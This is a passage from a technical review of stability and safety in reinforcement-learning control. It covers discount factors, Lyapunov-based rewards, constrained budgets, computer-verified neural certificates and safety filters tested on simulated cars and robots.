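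A finite discounted cost is therefore weak evidence of stability. *Wasserstein Policy Gradient for Entropy-Regularized Linear-Quadratic Control* (2026) proves that, for linear systems with quadratic costs, the cost is finite if and only if the loop would be stable with every step multiplied by √γ. With γ = 0.99, the cost is finite even for a state that grows by 0.5 per cent a step, which is almost 150-fold in 1,000 steps. *Policy iteration for discrete-time systems with discounted costs* (2024) treats finite cost without stability as an advantage, because an algorithm that repeatedly improves a policy can start from one that doesn't stabilise the system.

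Few people train agents with a discount factor as low as 1/3, but the threshold depends on the system and on the length of a time step. One example is a system that grows by only 0.5 per cent a step when left alone, with a penalty of 0.00001x² + u² at each step. Holding the state still takes an action of just 0.005x, which makes the two parts of the penalty similar in size. The calculation above gives a threshold of about 0.993 for this system, so with the common discount factor of 0.99, the state grows under the optimal policy.

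Stability tests that rely on the value function V tend to require a higher discount factor than the system needs. For the system whose next state is 2x + u, the test by Gaitsgory and colleagues works only for discount factors above 0.75. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (Long, Cortés and Atanasov, 2025) reports that the test by Postoyan and colleagues, which adds a second term to V, requires more than 0.809. The paper's own test gets closer to the true threshold of 1/3 by letting the Lyapunov function rise on single steps if a weighted average over several steps falls.

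### Unstable only between 0.02 and 0.12

In the scalar example, more foresight always helps. De Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues (2025), in *Discounted LQR*, show that this isn't true in general. (LQR stands for linear quadratic regulator, the optimal controller for a linear system with quadratic costs.) Their system has two state variables, a and b:

next a = −0.97a + 2u and next b = 3.88a + 0.97b − u

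The penalty at each step is 2a² + 3b² + 5u². The system settles without control. Under optimal control, it is stable for discount factors below 0.02, unstable from 0.02 to 0.12, and stable again above 0.12.

At a discount factor of zero, the agent never acts, because an action lowers reward now and raises it only later. At a slightly higher discount factor, it starts using u to reduce b. One unit of u takes 1 off b immediately but adds 2 to a, and a step later those 2 units of a add almost 8 to b. An agent with a discount factor of 0.05 gives this later harm very little weight. Its policy makes the state grow by about 2.6 per cent a step, although the system would have settled without any action.

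De Brusse and colleagues also give a necessary and sufficient test. The optimal loop is stable if and only if adding some quadratic term xᵀXx to γV gives a function that is positive away from the target and decreases at every step. Every stable linear loop has a quadratic Lyapunov function, so the proof chooses X to make the sum equal that function. The test is exact because it allows X to be negative in some directions, whereas earlier tests allowed only added terms that are never negative.

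In the example, V alone falls at every step only for discount factors of 0.97 or more. A simpler sufficient test from the same paper works for discount factors of 0.30 or more. An engineer who knows the matrices can compute the eigenvalues of the loop instead, so these tests are mainly useful when an algorithm has learned V from data.

Engineers often raise the discount factor in stages until the loop is stable. Raising it far enough does stabilise the loop here, but raising it from 0.01 to 0.05 makes a stable loop unstable.

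### Nonlinear systems and imperfect agents

For nonlinear systems, Postoyan and colleagues prove a weaker property. Under their assumptions on the system and the cost, for any bounded range of starting states and any small neighbourhood of the target, a discount factor close enough to 1 ensures that the optimal policy brings every state in the range into the neighbourhood. An earlier conference paper, *Stability of infinite-horizon optimal control with discounted cost*, applies the analysis to costs with an upper limit, which are common in reinforcement learning.

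With random disturbances, the guarantee is weaker still. *Robust Recurrence of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Optimal Control with Discounted Cost* (Moldenhauer, Nešić and colleagues, 2025) proves recurrence, which means the state keeps returning to a region around the target but may leave it between visits.

All these results concern the optimal policy, which trained agents only approximate. *Lyapunov Design for Robust and Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Westenbroek, Castañeda and colleagues, 2022) gives a bound on the acceptable error. A policy is stable if its total cost from every state x is below 1/(1 − γ) times the part of the step cost that depends on the state. For the system 2x + u with a discount factor of 0.9, any policy with a total cost below 10x² is stable. This bound is more than twice the optimal cost of 4.16x².

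However, the bound must hold in every state, and it shrinks to zero at the target. At x = 0.01 the total must be below 0.001. A neural network with a small constant error near the target will exceed the bound, and the state may hover near the target without converging. The average return normally reported in training can't rule this out.

### Rewards that favour movement

So far every cost has been zero at the target and positive elsewhere, but designers often reward something else, such as output or profit. Suppose a machine can be in condition A or B. Resting in A earns a reward of 1 per step, moving from A to B earns 4, and resting in B or moving back to A earns 0. Resting in A averages 1 per step and cycling averages 2, so an agent that maximises reward will cycle forever. Changing the discount factor doesn't make resting in A the better choice, because the discounted total from cycling,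 starting in A, is always more than twice the total from resting there.

Control engineers encounter the same problem in *economic predictive control*, where the planner minimises the running cost of a plant instead of its distance from a target. The condition under which settling is optimal is called *strict dissipativity*. It requires a *storage function* λ, bounded from below, such that

c(x, u) − c(at rest) + λ(x) − γ × λ(next x)

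is positive in every state except the chosen resting point, by an amount that grows with the distance from it.

Adding the two storage terms doesn't change which policy is best. Over a whole run, each −γλ(next x) cancels the discounted λ(x) from the following step, leaving only λ at the starting state, which no policy can influence. Potential-based reward shaping in machine learning uses the same cancellation. If a storage function exists, the economic problem therefore has the same solutions as one with a positive cost away from the resting point, and the earlier proofs apply to it.

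No storage function exists for the machine above. Relative to resting in A, the two moves of a round trip have a total cost of −2. Without discounting, the storage terms cancel over the round trip, so adding them can't make both costs positive.

If moving from A to B earns only 1.5, a storage function does exist, such as λ = 0 in A and −0.75 in B. Without discounting, once λ is included, each move between A and B earns 0.25 less than resting in A, and resting in B earns 1 less. With a discount factor below 0.5, the agent would still cycle between A and B, because it collects the 1.5 first and gives little weight to the next step, which earns nothing.

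Gaitsgory and colleagues give an example in which the optimal policy stabilises the system only if the state is constrained. The system is again 2x + u, but the penalty for each step is only u². If x may take any value, the best policy is to do nothing, which incurs no penalty but lets the state double at every step. If x must stay between −1 and 1, the agent has to act, and for discount factors γ between 0.5 and 1 the optimal policy multiplies the state by 1/(2γ) at each step, so the state converges to zero. The storage function is −1.5x², which is bounded from below only because x is bounded.

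The larger example is a model of a chemical reactor whose reward is the flow rate times the product concentration. The model satisfies strict dissipativity at a resting point where the feed runs at its maximum. In simulation, the reactor settled within about 0.001 of that point with a discount factor of 0.999, and visibly further away with factors of 0.9 and 0.8.

Quan (2026) notes in *A Paradigm Transition Bridging Control Theory and Machine Learning* that, under suitable conditions, a stable policy is optimal for some cost. A designer who already has a stable policy can use this result to construct a matching reward. The result doesn't help someone who has chosen a reward for commercial reasons and wants to know whether the agent will settle.

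### Budgets for expected harm

Gaitsgory and colleagues consider only policies that never break a limit. A learning agent usually can't restrict itself this way, because it doesn't know in advance which actions lead to a violation. The standard alternative is the *constrained Markov decision process*, in which the agent receives a reward and a separate safety cost at each step. It maximises the expected total reward while keeping the expected total safety cost within a fixed bound.

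An agent that crashes once in 100 episodes, at a cost of 100, has an average cost of 1 per episode. So does an agent that incurs a cost of 1 in every episode, for instance by driving too close to the kerb. Both agents stay within a budget of 1, so the one with the higher reward counts as better. The average is also taken over starting states, so an agent can stay within the budget even if it crashes every time it meets a rare situation, such as ice.

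Discounting can weaken the constraint further. With γ = 0.99, a crash that costs 100 at step 500 counts as 0.66, so a policy that crashes then in every episode stays within a budget of 1. Many experiments avoid this by adding up the safety cost without discounting.

A budget on expected cost also limits how likely an individual run is to fail. If a crash has a cost of 100 and the expected undiscounted cost is at most 1, the probability that an episode ends in a crash is at most 1%. A budget of zero allows violations only with probability zero, which is close to what a safe set provides. Expected cost also remains meaningful when disturbances are unbounded and no policy can rule out a violation. When disturbances are bounded, a filter built on a safe set protects every run and, under certain conditions, still allows the agent to learn the best safe policy.

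### A PID controller for the penalty

Many algorithms enforce the budget with a penalty. The agent maximises reward minus μ times the safety cost, where μ is a Lagrange multiplier. The algorithm raises μ when the measured cost exceeds the budget and lowers it when the cost is below the budget.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) observed in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that this rule is integral control. μ is proportional to the running total of the error, which is the measured cost minus the budget. As with the rod, integral action alone tends to overshoot, which here means that the agent exceeds its budget during training. They therefore added a proportional term, and a derivative term that responds only when the cost is rising.

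Suppose the budget is 1 and the measured cost falls from 5 to 3 to 1 over three updates. With an integral gain of 0.1, μ rises from 0.4 to 0.6 and stays there, so it is still at its highest when the cost reaches the budget. Adding a proportional gain of 0.5 changes the sequence to 2.4, 1.6 and 0.6, so the penalty is strong when the violation is large and eases off as the cost approaches the budget. The running total can't fall below zero, which prevents a form of windup in which a long safe period would delay the response to the next violation.

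In Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks from OpenAI, Stooke and colleagues found that the extra terms damped the oscillations and reduced violations during training. But the theorem about PID gains doesn't extend to this use, because the controlled system is now the training process, and nobody has bounds on how a neural network's behaviour responds to a change in μ.

Even if the loop converges, it converges to the budget, and the agent will use the full budget when risky behaviour earns more reward. Rare accidents are also hard to measure. If an agent crashes in 1 per cent of episodes, about 60 per cent of 50-episode batches will contain no crash. After such a batch, the software records zero crashes and lowers the penalty.

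### Paying the agent to reduce a Lyapunov function

If an agent finds the best policy for a reward based on a Lyapunov function, it may be possible to prove that the policy is stable, even with heavy discounting. Using such a reward is not enough by itself to prove stability.

Westenbroek and colleagues take a candidate control Lyapunov function W and add its change, W(next x) − W(x), to the cost of every step. Without discounting, this leaves the best policy unchanged because the added terms cancel, as they do with storage functions. With discounting, they don't cancel, and they favour policies that reduce W early.

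They prove that the optimal policy is stable for every discount factor if, in each state, some action reduces W by at least the cost of the step. Model predictive control places the same condition on the terminal cost, and W = 5x² satisfies it for the system 2x + u. With W in the reward, the optimal policy multiplies the state by 0.33 at each step when the discount factor is 0, by 0.34 when it is 0.25 and by 0.38 when it is 1. Without W, the state grew by a factor of 1.22 per step at a discount factor of 0.25.

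A low discount factor also makes learning faster, because the agent has to predict less of the future. Westenbroek and colleagues used a discount factor of zero to improve an existing controller on a real four-legged robot, the Unitree A1. After training on five minutes of data, the robot followed its commanded speed much more closely. When they attached an unmodelled load of a third of the robot's mass, training on one minute of data cut the tracking error by about two thirds. In a simulated version of the speed task, their method needed about 2,000 steps to reach a given accuracy, while a standard cost needed 24,000.

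These trials measure tracking and learning speed but don't establish that W met the condition on the real robot. Westenbroek and colleagues acknowledge that the method helps only if W is a reasonable guess. They show this with a pendulum whose W ignores the limits of its motor. As they tighten those limits, W becomes a worse guide because the motor can't reduce W at every step. The agent then needs a higher discount factor to learn that it must swing the pendulum up.

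*Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Olkin, Compton and Ames, 2026) proves a stronger result, with a guaranteed rate of convergence. It assumes the designer knows a function W and a controller that reduces W by at least a fraction *a* at every step. In the basic version, the reward at each step is −W(x), minus a penalty if W falls by less than that fraction.

1. The designer's controller never incurs the penalty, and under it W shrinks at least as fast as (1 − a)ᵏ. Its total discounted cost is therefore at most W(x)/(1 − γ(1 − a)), and the optimal cost V(x) can't be higher.
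2. The next step costs at least W(x), which by the first step is at least (1 − γ(1 − a)) × V(x).
3. Since γ × V(next x) is V(x) minus the cost of the step, it is at most γ(1 − a) × V(x). So V shrinks by at least the fraction a at every step.

This holds for any discount factor between 0 and 1, because actions do not themselves reduce the reward and the agent has no reason to delay a correction. The proof does not use the penalty, so a reward of −W at every step would be enough.

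The rewards that engineers use in practice reintroduce the problem. They penalise large actions and replace the cost W with a reward proportional to e^(−W/σ²), where σ sets the scale. Far from the target this reward is almost flat, so an agent there loses little by drifting further away. The proof then needs an additional condition. If a is 0.1 and actions are not penalised, this condition limits the proof to states with W below about 2.4σ² for a discount factor of 0.99, and below 0.64σ² for 0.9. Penalising actions shrinks this region further.

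Olkin and colleagues also show that the state stays near the target if the learned action is always within some fixed distance of the optimal one. To apply this result to a particular robot, an engineer would need to bound that distance, but the optimal policy for a humanoid is unknown.

Olkin and colleagues tested the practical reward on a simple simulated system, a mass that the agent pushes back and forth, and the runs from all 2,000 sampled starts stayed within the theoretical bound. They also trained a policy for a humanoid, the Unitree G1, which went from standing still into a steady walk. The theorem doesn't cover this second test, because it concerns convergence to a single point in a system that moves smoothly, whereas a walking robot follows a repeating cycle and its velocity jumps whenever a foot hits the ground. They list both gaps as future work, along with the effects of the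 neural network and of the agent's random actions during training.

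## Computer-checked certificates for learned controllers

The stability conditions for reward-maximising agents must hold in every state of a region, but training visits only finitely many, so a proof must also cover the states in between. Software can now check the whole region for small neural networks that control systems with a few state variables, but it tends to run out of time on larger systems.

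### Proposing and refuting

A common approach is to train the controller together with a second network, which serves as a candidate Lyapunov function V. Training penalises every sampled state where V is not positive or does not decrease. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how the verifier then looks for errors.

1. A fast search starts from many states at once and moves each one in the direction that brings it closest to violating the conditions.
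2. If the search finds a violation, that state joins the training data and the networks train again.
3. If it finds none, a slower program, the *verifier*, tries to prove that the region contains no violation. It may succeed, find a violation that the search missed, or run out of time.

Early candidates for V are often badly wrong. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) shows a network of eight neurons that divides the plane into sixteen regions and violates the conditions in ten of them. The training algorithm uses each violation to improve V where it fails.

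The proof doesn't depend on where the candidate certificate function came from. *LLM2Cert* (2026) has language models propose these functions, then checks them with a logic solver and with Lean, a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the rules. But a proof covers only the exact controller the verifier examined, so someone has to run the verifier again if the agent keeps learning.

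### How a verifier covers every state

An engineer can use a *satisfiability modulo theories* (SMT) solver to search for a counterexample, which is a state in the region where V is not positive or does not fall. The solver either returns one or proves that none exists. Solvers for nonlinear equations, such as dReal, work with a small numerical tolerance, so a state they report may only come close to violating a condition, but a proof that no violation exists is exact.

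The solver has to split the problem into cases, and neural networks produce a great many. The most common type of neuron, the ReLU, outputs its input when the input is positive (active) and zero otherwise (inactive). A network of 30 ReLUs has about a billion combinations of active and inactive neurons.

Most combinations of active and inactive neurons never occur, and Yarbrough and colleagues' software lists only those that do. For one system with nine state variables, their Lyapunov network has 24 neurons and almost 17 million conceivable combinations, but only 184 occur. Each of the 184 corresponds to a region where the network's output, V, is linear, so checking that V is positive at the region's corners is enough to show that it is positive throughout. The constant slope within each region also makes it easier to check that V decreases as the system evolves.

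α,β-CROWN, the verifier in Li and colleagues' tutorial, uses *bound propagation*. It takes a whole box of states and computes a guaranteed lower limit on how much V falls anywhere in the box. If the limit is positive, the box is finished. Otherwise the software cuts the box into smaller ones and tries again.

The earlier loop x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + x(k)² with V = x² shows why cutting a range of states into pieces helps. Every step from a state between x = 0.2 and x = 0.4 reduces V by at least 0.02. The crudest method bounds V before and after the step separately. It finds that V is at least 0.04 before and at most 0.13 after, so it can't rule out an increase. These bounds come from different states, x = 0.2 and x = 0.4. If the range is cut at 0.25, 0.3, 0.35 and 0.375, the same method shows that V decreases from every state in each of the five pieces.

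α,β-CROWN needs fewer cuts because it bounds each part of the calculation by straight lines that still depend on the state. If a ReLU's input lies between −1 and 3, for example, its output is at most 0.75 × (input + 1). If the input can only be positive, or only negative, the line is exact, and smaller boxes make this more likely. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) also bounds how sharply the function curves, which takes a little longer per box but eliminates many boxes sooner.

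Cutting boxes into smaller ones doesn't help at the target itself. In the example, any box that contains zero, however small, has a smallest V of zero before the step and a largest V above zero after it. Li and colleagues therefore allow a small tolerance, and Yarbrough and colleagues disregard violations very close to the target. Such a check proves convergence only to a small neighbourhood of the target, unless a separate argument, usually based on the linearised system, proves convergence inside it.

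V can decrease everywhere in a box that is not entirely inside the region of attraction, as in the earlier example with the same loop. Li and colleagues therefore have the verifier check that, for every state in the box, either V decreases or the state lies outside a chosen level set of V. The certificate then applies to the level set.

### From hand-made controllers to trained ones

Combining Lyapunov functions with reinforcement learning predates these verifiers. Long and colleagues recount that Theodore Perkins and Andrew Barto (2002) let an agent learn when to switch between controllers that engineers had designed with Lyapunov methods. If a single Lyapunov function decreases under every controller, the agent can switch at any time, and nobody has to analyse what it has learned.

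Felix Berkenkamp and co-authors (2017) developed an algorithm for systems whose dynamics are partly unknown. It estimates the dynamics with a Gaussian process and certifies a state only if V falls for every model within the confidence range. More data narrow that range, so the certified region can grow as the agent learns. The guarantee holds with high probability and depends on the assumptions behind the Gaussian process.

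Ya-Chien Chang and co-authors (2019) trained neural networks as Lyapunov functions and verified them with an SMT solver. Later groups tried mixed-integer programming, which works through the on-off combinations of neurons. Lujie Yang and co-authors (2024) combined a fast search for violations with the neural network verifier α,β-CROWN.

### A Lyapunov function that may rise

Long and colleagues noticed that the usual condition asks for more than convergence requires. A pendulum with a weak motor has to swing back and forth before it can stand upright, and it is hard to find a function that falls at every step of that motion. They require only that a weighted average over the next M steps be lower than the present value:

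(1/M) × (σ₁V(x₁) + … + σ_M V(x_M)) < V(x)

Here x₁ to x_M are the next M states, and the weights σ are non-negative and average at least 1. With two steps and weights of 0.4 and 1.6, the left side is 0.2V(x₁) + 0.8V(x₂). V may then rise from 10 to 20 and fall to 6, because 4 + 4.8 = 8.8, which is less than 10.

The loop still converges. Since the weights average at least 1, at least one of the next M values must be lower than the present one. The same argument applies from that lower value, which gives a sequence of decreasing values, each at most M steps after the last.

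For the system 2x + u with discounted cost, two steps with weights of 1.54 and 0.46 lower the provable threshold for the discount factor from 0.809 to 0.623. More steps bring the provable threshold closer to the true threshold of 1/3.

#### Policies that were already trained

An agent's value function estimates its future cost, so Long and colleagues use it as the starting point for a certificate. They take the difference between the value at each state and the value at the target, then add a correction from a second network and a small multiple of the squared distance to the target, which keeps the sum positive. A third network sets the weights σ for each state. Training penalises violations of the multi-step condition at sampled states and leaves the policy fixed.

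They applied this to a pendulum with M = 15 and to a pole on a cart with M = 20. The pendulum has the same proportions as the rod with the weak motor. Excluding a small ball around the target, the condition held at all 10,000 states sampled for the pendulum and all 1,000,000 sampled for the cart and pole.

This test checks only samples, so it can't prove that the policies are stable everywhere, though they may well be. A failing region that spans 4 per cent of the range of each of the cart-pole's four variables makes up less than three millionths of the whole space. If the samples are drawn uniformly at random, a million of them would all miss it about one time in thirteen.

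#### Controllers trained together with their certificates

In the same paper, Long and colleagues trained controllers and Lyapunov functions together and verified them with α,β-CROWN. The proofs apply to the stated models. The table gives the size of the certified region for different numbers of steps, in the units of each system's state space.

| System | State variables | One step | Two steps | Three steps | Share of the examined box (three steps) |
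|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 42.87 | 76.68 | 89.59 | 16% |
| Vehicle following a circular path | 2 | 21.81 | 23.42 | 23.93 | 66% |
| Drone moving in a vertical plane | 6 | 103.26 | 109.45 | 113.53 | 4% |

Using three steps more than doubles the region for the pendulum but adds only about 10 per cent for the other two systems. Verification takes longer because the software must also bound every intermediate state. The software can't yet handle weights set by a network, so Long and colleagues fixed them in advance.

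The verified pendulum is much easier to control than the sampled one. Its motor can supply 6 newton-metres, about eight times the largest torque that gravity exerts on the pendulum, so it can lift the pendulum without first swinging it back and forth. The verified networks are also tiny. The drone's controller, for example, has two layers of eight neurons. The harder task, swinging up with a weak motor, has only been tested by sampling.

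#### Convergence without a safe set

A multi-step certificate proves convergence, but its level sets are not safe sets. In the example where V goes from 10 to 20 to 6, the state leaves the set where V is at most 10 and returns one step later. If there is a wall at V = 15, the system hits it before V falls to 6.

The verifier also checks that the next M states stay inside the box, so a system that starts in the certified region never leaves the box, even when it briefly leaves the region. If the box lies within the system's limits, the system is safe from every starting state in the certified region.

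Fixed weights also make it possible to recover an ordinary Lyapunov function. For the weights 0.4 and 1.6, the sum V(x) + 0.8V(next x) falls at every step, going from 26 to 24.8 in the example. Its level sets inside the certified region are safe sets. Long and colleagues propose a similar sum in their appendix, with a weight below 0.2, but that sum can rise. With a weight of 0.1, it rises from 12 to 20.6 in the same example.

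### Learning Zubov's equation

In *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions*, Liu, Meng and colleagues at the University of Waterloo (2023) give the training a more precise goal. They train a network to solve Zubov's equation, whose exact solution is below 1 inside the region of attraction and nowhere else. The training penalises the amount by which the network fails to satisfy the equation at sampled states. An SMT solver then checks the Lyapunov conditions.

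The network can provide a valid certificate even though it never solves the equation exactly. In the earlier example, where x changes at the rate −x + x³, the exact solution is x² and the region of attraction runs from −1 to 1. Suppose the network learns 1.05x² instead. The value of this function still decreases as the system moves from any point between −1 and 1 other than the target. The function is below 1 for x between −0.976 and 0.976, so the certificate leaves out less than 3 per cent of the region.

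Liu and colleagues report that their functions outperform those from sum-of-squares programming on several nonlinear examples. The group is developing the method into an open-source toolbox, according to the University of Waterloo's *Who watches the AI watchman?*. *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025) extends the approach to systems with random disturbances, certifying a region from which the state converges with a certain probability.

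Quartz, Zhou and colleagues (2024), from the same university, also worked on the agents themselves. *Stochastic Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees for Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems* reports that trained agents tend to get close to the target and then keep oscillating around it. A Lyapunov function can't certify that such an agent converges to the target, so the policy has to be changed first.

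Their algorithm collects data whenever the agent is near the target, fits a linear model to the data and computes the optimal linear controller for that model. An extra term in the training objective moves the policy's slope at the target towards that of this controller. After training, the algorithm subtracts any action the policy takes at the target, so that the system can rest there. In simulation, the resulting policies stabilised systems that standard algorithms failed to stabilise, and an SMT-based toolbox confirmed that the policies were stable.

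### A safety filter learned without a model

The predictive safety filter needs a model to compute which plans are valid. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* keeps the form of that filter's quadratic program but lets an agent learn the constraints by trial and error. The agent earns reward for leaving proposed actions unchanged and loses reward when the system breaks a limit.

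In simulations of a cart and pole whose controller received heavy noise, the unfiltered system broke its limits in 85 per cent of time steps. An ordinary neural network trained as a filter reduced this to 9.6 per cent. The learned quadratic program reduced it to zero over 100 episodes and needed about one thirty-sixth as many arithmetic operations per step as the model-based predictive filter.

The predictive filter found no valid plan at this noise level, but this is weak evidence against such filters because this one also failed on a system whose model it knew exactly. The proof of recursive feasibility rules out failure with an exact model for any filter that has a valid terminal set and starts from a state with a valid plan.

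The paper also gives a condition for proving that the learned filter is safe. For every state in a chosen set and every action that might be proposed, the next state must remain in the set. The paper writes the search for the worst case as a single optimisation problem by replacing the filter with the conditions that its optimal solution must satisfy. This problem is hard to solve exactly, but sum-of-squares methods can bound the worst case, and the set is proved safe if the bound rules out leaving it.

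The filter learns without a model, but the proof needs the matrices of a linear model to compute the next state. The proof also assumes that the filter solves its quadratic program exactly, whereas the fast version stops after a fixed number of iterations, typically ten. The search skips any state for which the learned program has no solution, so such states have to be ruled out separately. The paper doesn't report solving the condition for any of its three test systems, so the zero violations it reports are a simulation result.

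### How many state variables

The largest system with a learned controller verified by these methods is the drone in a vertical plane, which has six state variables, compared with twelve for a drone that flies in three dimensions.

Yarbrough and colleagues verified a nine-variable system in 17 seconds, but the system has no learned controller. It models an epidemic that spreads between nine groups and dies out. In this model, if the epidemic dies out when infections are rare, a suitable weighted sum of the infection levels is a Lyapunov function for any number of groups, so verifying nine variables is less of an achievement than it seems.

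Only two systems in the same study have neural controllers, a pendulum with two variables and a two-joint robot arm with four. The pendulum took 11 seconds and the arm 53 minutes, even though the arm's joints could move only 22.5 degrees either way. Part of the difference comes from the arm's larger controller. Two of the three competing tools exceeded the one-hour limit on the arm, and the third stopped with an error.

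The main obstacle is the number of boxes, which can grow exponentially with the number of variables, like the number of points in a reachability grid. Verifiers avoid much of this growth by splitting boxes only where necessary, but this isn't guaranteed to work. Yarbrough and colleagues prove that checking a Lyapunov function made of ReLU neurons is *co-NP-complete*. One state that violates the Lyapunov conditions is enough to refute a wrong candidate, but every known method for confirming a correct one can take exponential time in the worst case.

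Some researchers build verification into training. This removes the separate verification step, but the computation required still grows with the number of variables. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) trains on whole sets of states instead of single points, so the barrier function is valid once training converges. Its examples include a linear system with four variables. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) takes a similar approach for systems with random disturbances and handles up to five variables.

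Engineers can also simplify the model. One benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) replaces the equations of the six-variable drone with a small ReLU network trained to imitate them. The verifier then doesn't have to handle sines and cosines, but the proof covers only the imitation model. To apply it to the drone, an engineer would also have to bound the difference between the two.

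Statistical methods can handle much larger systems. *SCORE* (2026) searches for the worst states at random and uses extreme value theory, the statistics of rare extremes, to estimate how bad the worst unseen state could be, though this estimate is not a proof. It handled a linear system with 500 variables, while the combinations of neural networks and SMT solvers in its comparison failed beyond two. But the eigenvalues of a linear system's matrix determine its stability exactly, so the comparison mainly shows how much computation the neural methods need even when a simple exact test exists. Long and colleagues have not yet tried even their sampled test on a humanoid or a dexterous robot hand.

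## Experiments with safety-filtered learning in simulation and on machines

The neural networks that make humanoid robots walk are far too large for today's verifiers. Engineers can instead leave the network unverified and put a safety filter around it. Many researchers have assumed that the filter lowers the agent's reward, because an agent that can't try every action might miss the best ones.

### What a perfect filter costs

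*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a *perfect* safety filter does not reduce the agent's performance in the long run. A perfect filter passes every action that is certain to keep the system in the largest safe set, and replaces every other action with one that is. The agent maximises expected discounted reward, and the probability of ever breaking a safety constraint must be exactly zero, which is much stricter than a limit on expected harm.

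The theorem has three parts. It assumes that a perfect filter exists, that every training run starts in the safe set, that rewards are bounded, and that the system, the reward and the filter don't change over time.

1. No run leaves the safe set, whatever the learning algorithm does.
2. An algorithm that provably converges on ordinary problems of this kind also converges with the filter in place.
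3. If the agent's policy comes within ε of the best possible total reward in the filtered environment, then the policy and the filter together come within ε of the best safe policy.

The proof of the third part treats the filter as part of the environment. The best value of a state is the maximum, over all actions, of the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Over all the agent's actions, a perfect filter outputs every safe action and no others, so the maximum is the same as if the agent chose directly from the safe actions. Both problems therefore have the same equation for the best value, which has only one solution because of discounting.

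The guarantee applies to the policy and the filter together. When the car from the earlier examples is 25 m from the wall at 20 m/s, only full braking is safe, so the filter turns every request into full braking. The agent earns the same reward whether it requests full throttle or full braking, so it has no reason to learn to brake. If someone removes the filter after training, the car may drive into the wall.

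Few real filters are perfect. A barrier filter, for example, makes the car brake earlier than necessary. An agent behind this filter can still learn the best policy the filter permits, but the car will arrive later than it would under the best safe policy. The theorem also doesn't cover how fast the agent learns, and its second part holds only if the agent explores enough behind the filter.

### Two filters for a simulated car

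Oh and colleagues tested the idea in Safety Gymnasium with a small simulated car. In one task the car drives to a goal among four pillars, and in the other it follows the edge of a circle as fast as it can. A square wall surrounds each course, and crossing the wall or hitting a pillar counts as a violation. The car's sensors supply 72 numbers in the first task and 40 in the second, too many to compute reachability on a grid. They therefore trained a fallback policy to avoid obstacles and a network to estimate the safety value of each state, and built two filters from the policy and the network.

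The value-based filter passes an action if the network rates it as safe and otherwise applies the fallback. It has no formal guarantee, because the network only approximates the true value.

The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy. It allows the action only if the simulated car comes almost to a standstill without a collision. Because a stationary car stays safe in this simulator, this check is enough to prove safety.

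1. At the start, the fallback can stop the car safely.
2. If an action passes, the simulation has already found a safe way to stop after it.
3. If an action fails, the car follows the fallback, and the last successful simulation has already checked that this leads to a safe stop.

If the fallback is a badly trained network, the filter will reject more actions and the car will stop more often, but it still won't crash. This guarantee requires the simulation to predict the car's motion correctly, which is easy when the car is also simulated.

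Each method had five training runs of 100,000 steps on the goal task and 150,000 on the circle task. There were no violations with the rollout filter and some with the value-based filter, though fewer than with either baseline. One baseline was soft actor-critic, a standard learning algorithm, with each episode ending at the first violation. The other was constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which keeps expected violations within a set limit.

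On the goal task, both filtered agents earned as much reward as soft actor-critic, and CPO matched them only after much longer training. On the circle task, the agent with the rollout filter learned fastest and ended with the highest reward. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter removed the unproductive attempts in which an agent drives fast into the wall. They don't report how often either filter intervened.

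Zero violations follow from the rollout filter's proof, so the experiment mainly checks the software, because one violation would have exposed an error. The experiment is the only evidence for the value-based filter, and it is somewhat flattering because Oh and colleagues tried several thresholds and kept the one with the highest return and the fewest violations. Their counts also leave out the fallback policy's earlier training in the simulator, which lasted 2 million steps, more than ten times as long as the training of the agents in the comparison. On a real car, any crashes during that earlier training would count too.

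### Training with the filter or adding it later

Engineers often add a safety filter to an agent after training. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured the drawbacks of this approach in *FAITH*. Their filter is itself a neural network, so it can correct all 29 of a humanoid's joint commands at once without solving an optimisation problem at every step.

A second network, the *safety critic*, estimates the worst harm that will follow an action if the robot then does everything it can to limit it. For a robot near a person, harm is how far any part of the robot enters the space around the person. The filter network learns to minimise

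(size of the correction)² + λ × (predicted harm above the permitted level)

where λ is a large number. The task policy learns from its reward alone, in an environment where the filter corrects its actions.

Like the soft constraints in predictive control, the formula gives an answer even if no action is safe. If D is the greatest possible distance between two actions, switching to the action with the lowest predicted harm adds at most D² to the first term. The predicted harm of the action that minimises the whole formula is therefore at most D²/λ above the lowest available, because otherwise switching would lower the total. This bound applies to the critic's prediction, which may be wrong.

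The first test is a version of the car and the wall. A mass moves on a line and must stay between −1 and 1, and its acceleration can't exceed 1. The reward draws it towards points outside the limits. Of 4,096 random starting states, 350 lay outside the largest safe set. The trained controllers kept the mass safe when it started in any of the others.

If the starts were independent, 3,746 successes without a violation give 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 0.08 per cent. At that rate, a run of this length would still have no violations about one time in 20. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, Zhang and colleagues would have needed 3 million successes, and the result would still apply only to similar starting states in the same simulator.

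They then varied how they trained the task policy, both on this system and on the circle task from Safety Gymnasium. The table gives averages over the training runs.

| Training of the task policy | Mass on a line: return | Safe runs | Circle task: return | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the filter, while the filter also learns | −220.6 | 100% | 19.2 | 100% |
| With a finished filter | −221.1 | 99.98% | 18.5 | 100% |
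| Without experiencing the filter's corrections | −230.5 | 97.5% | 9.0 | 98.4% |

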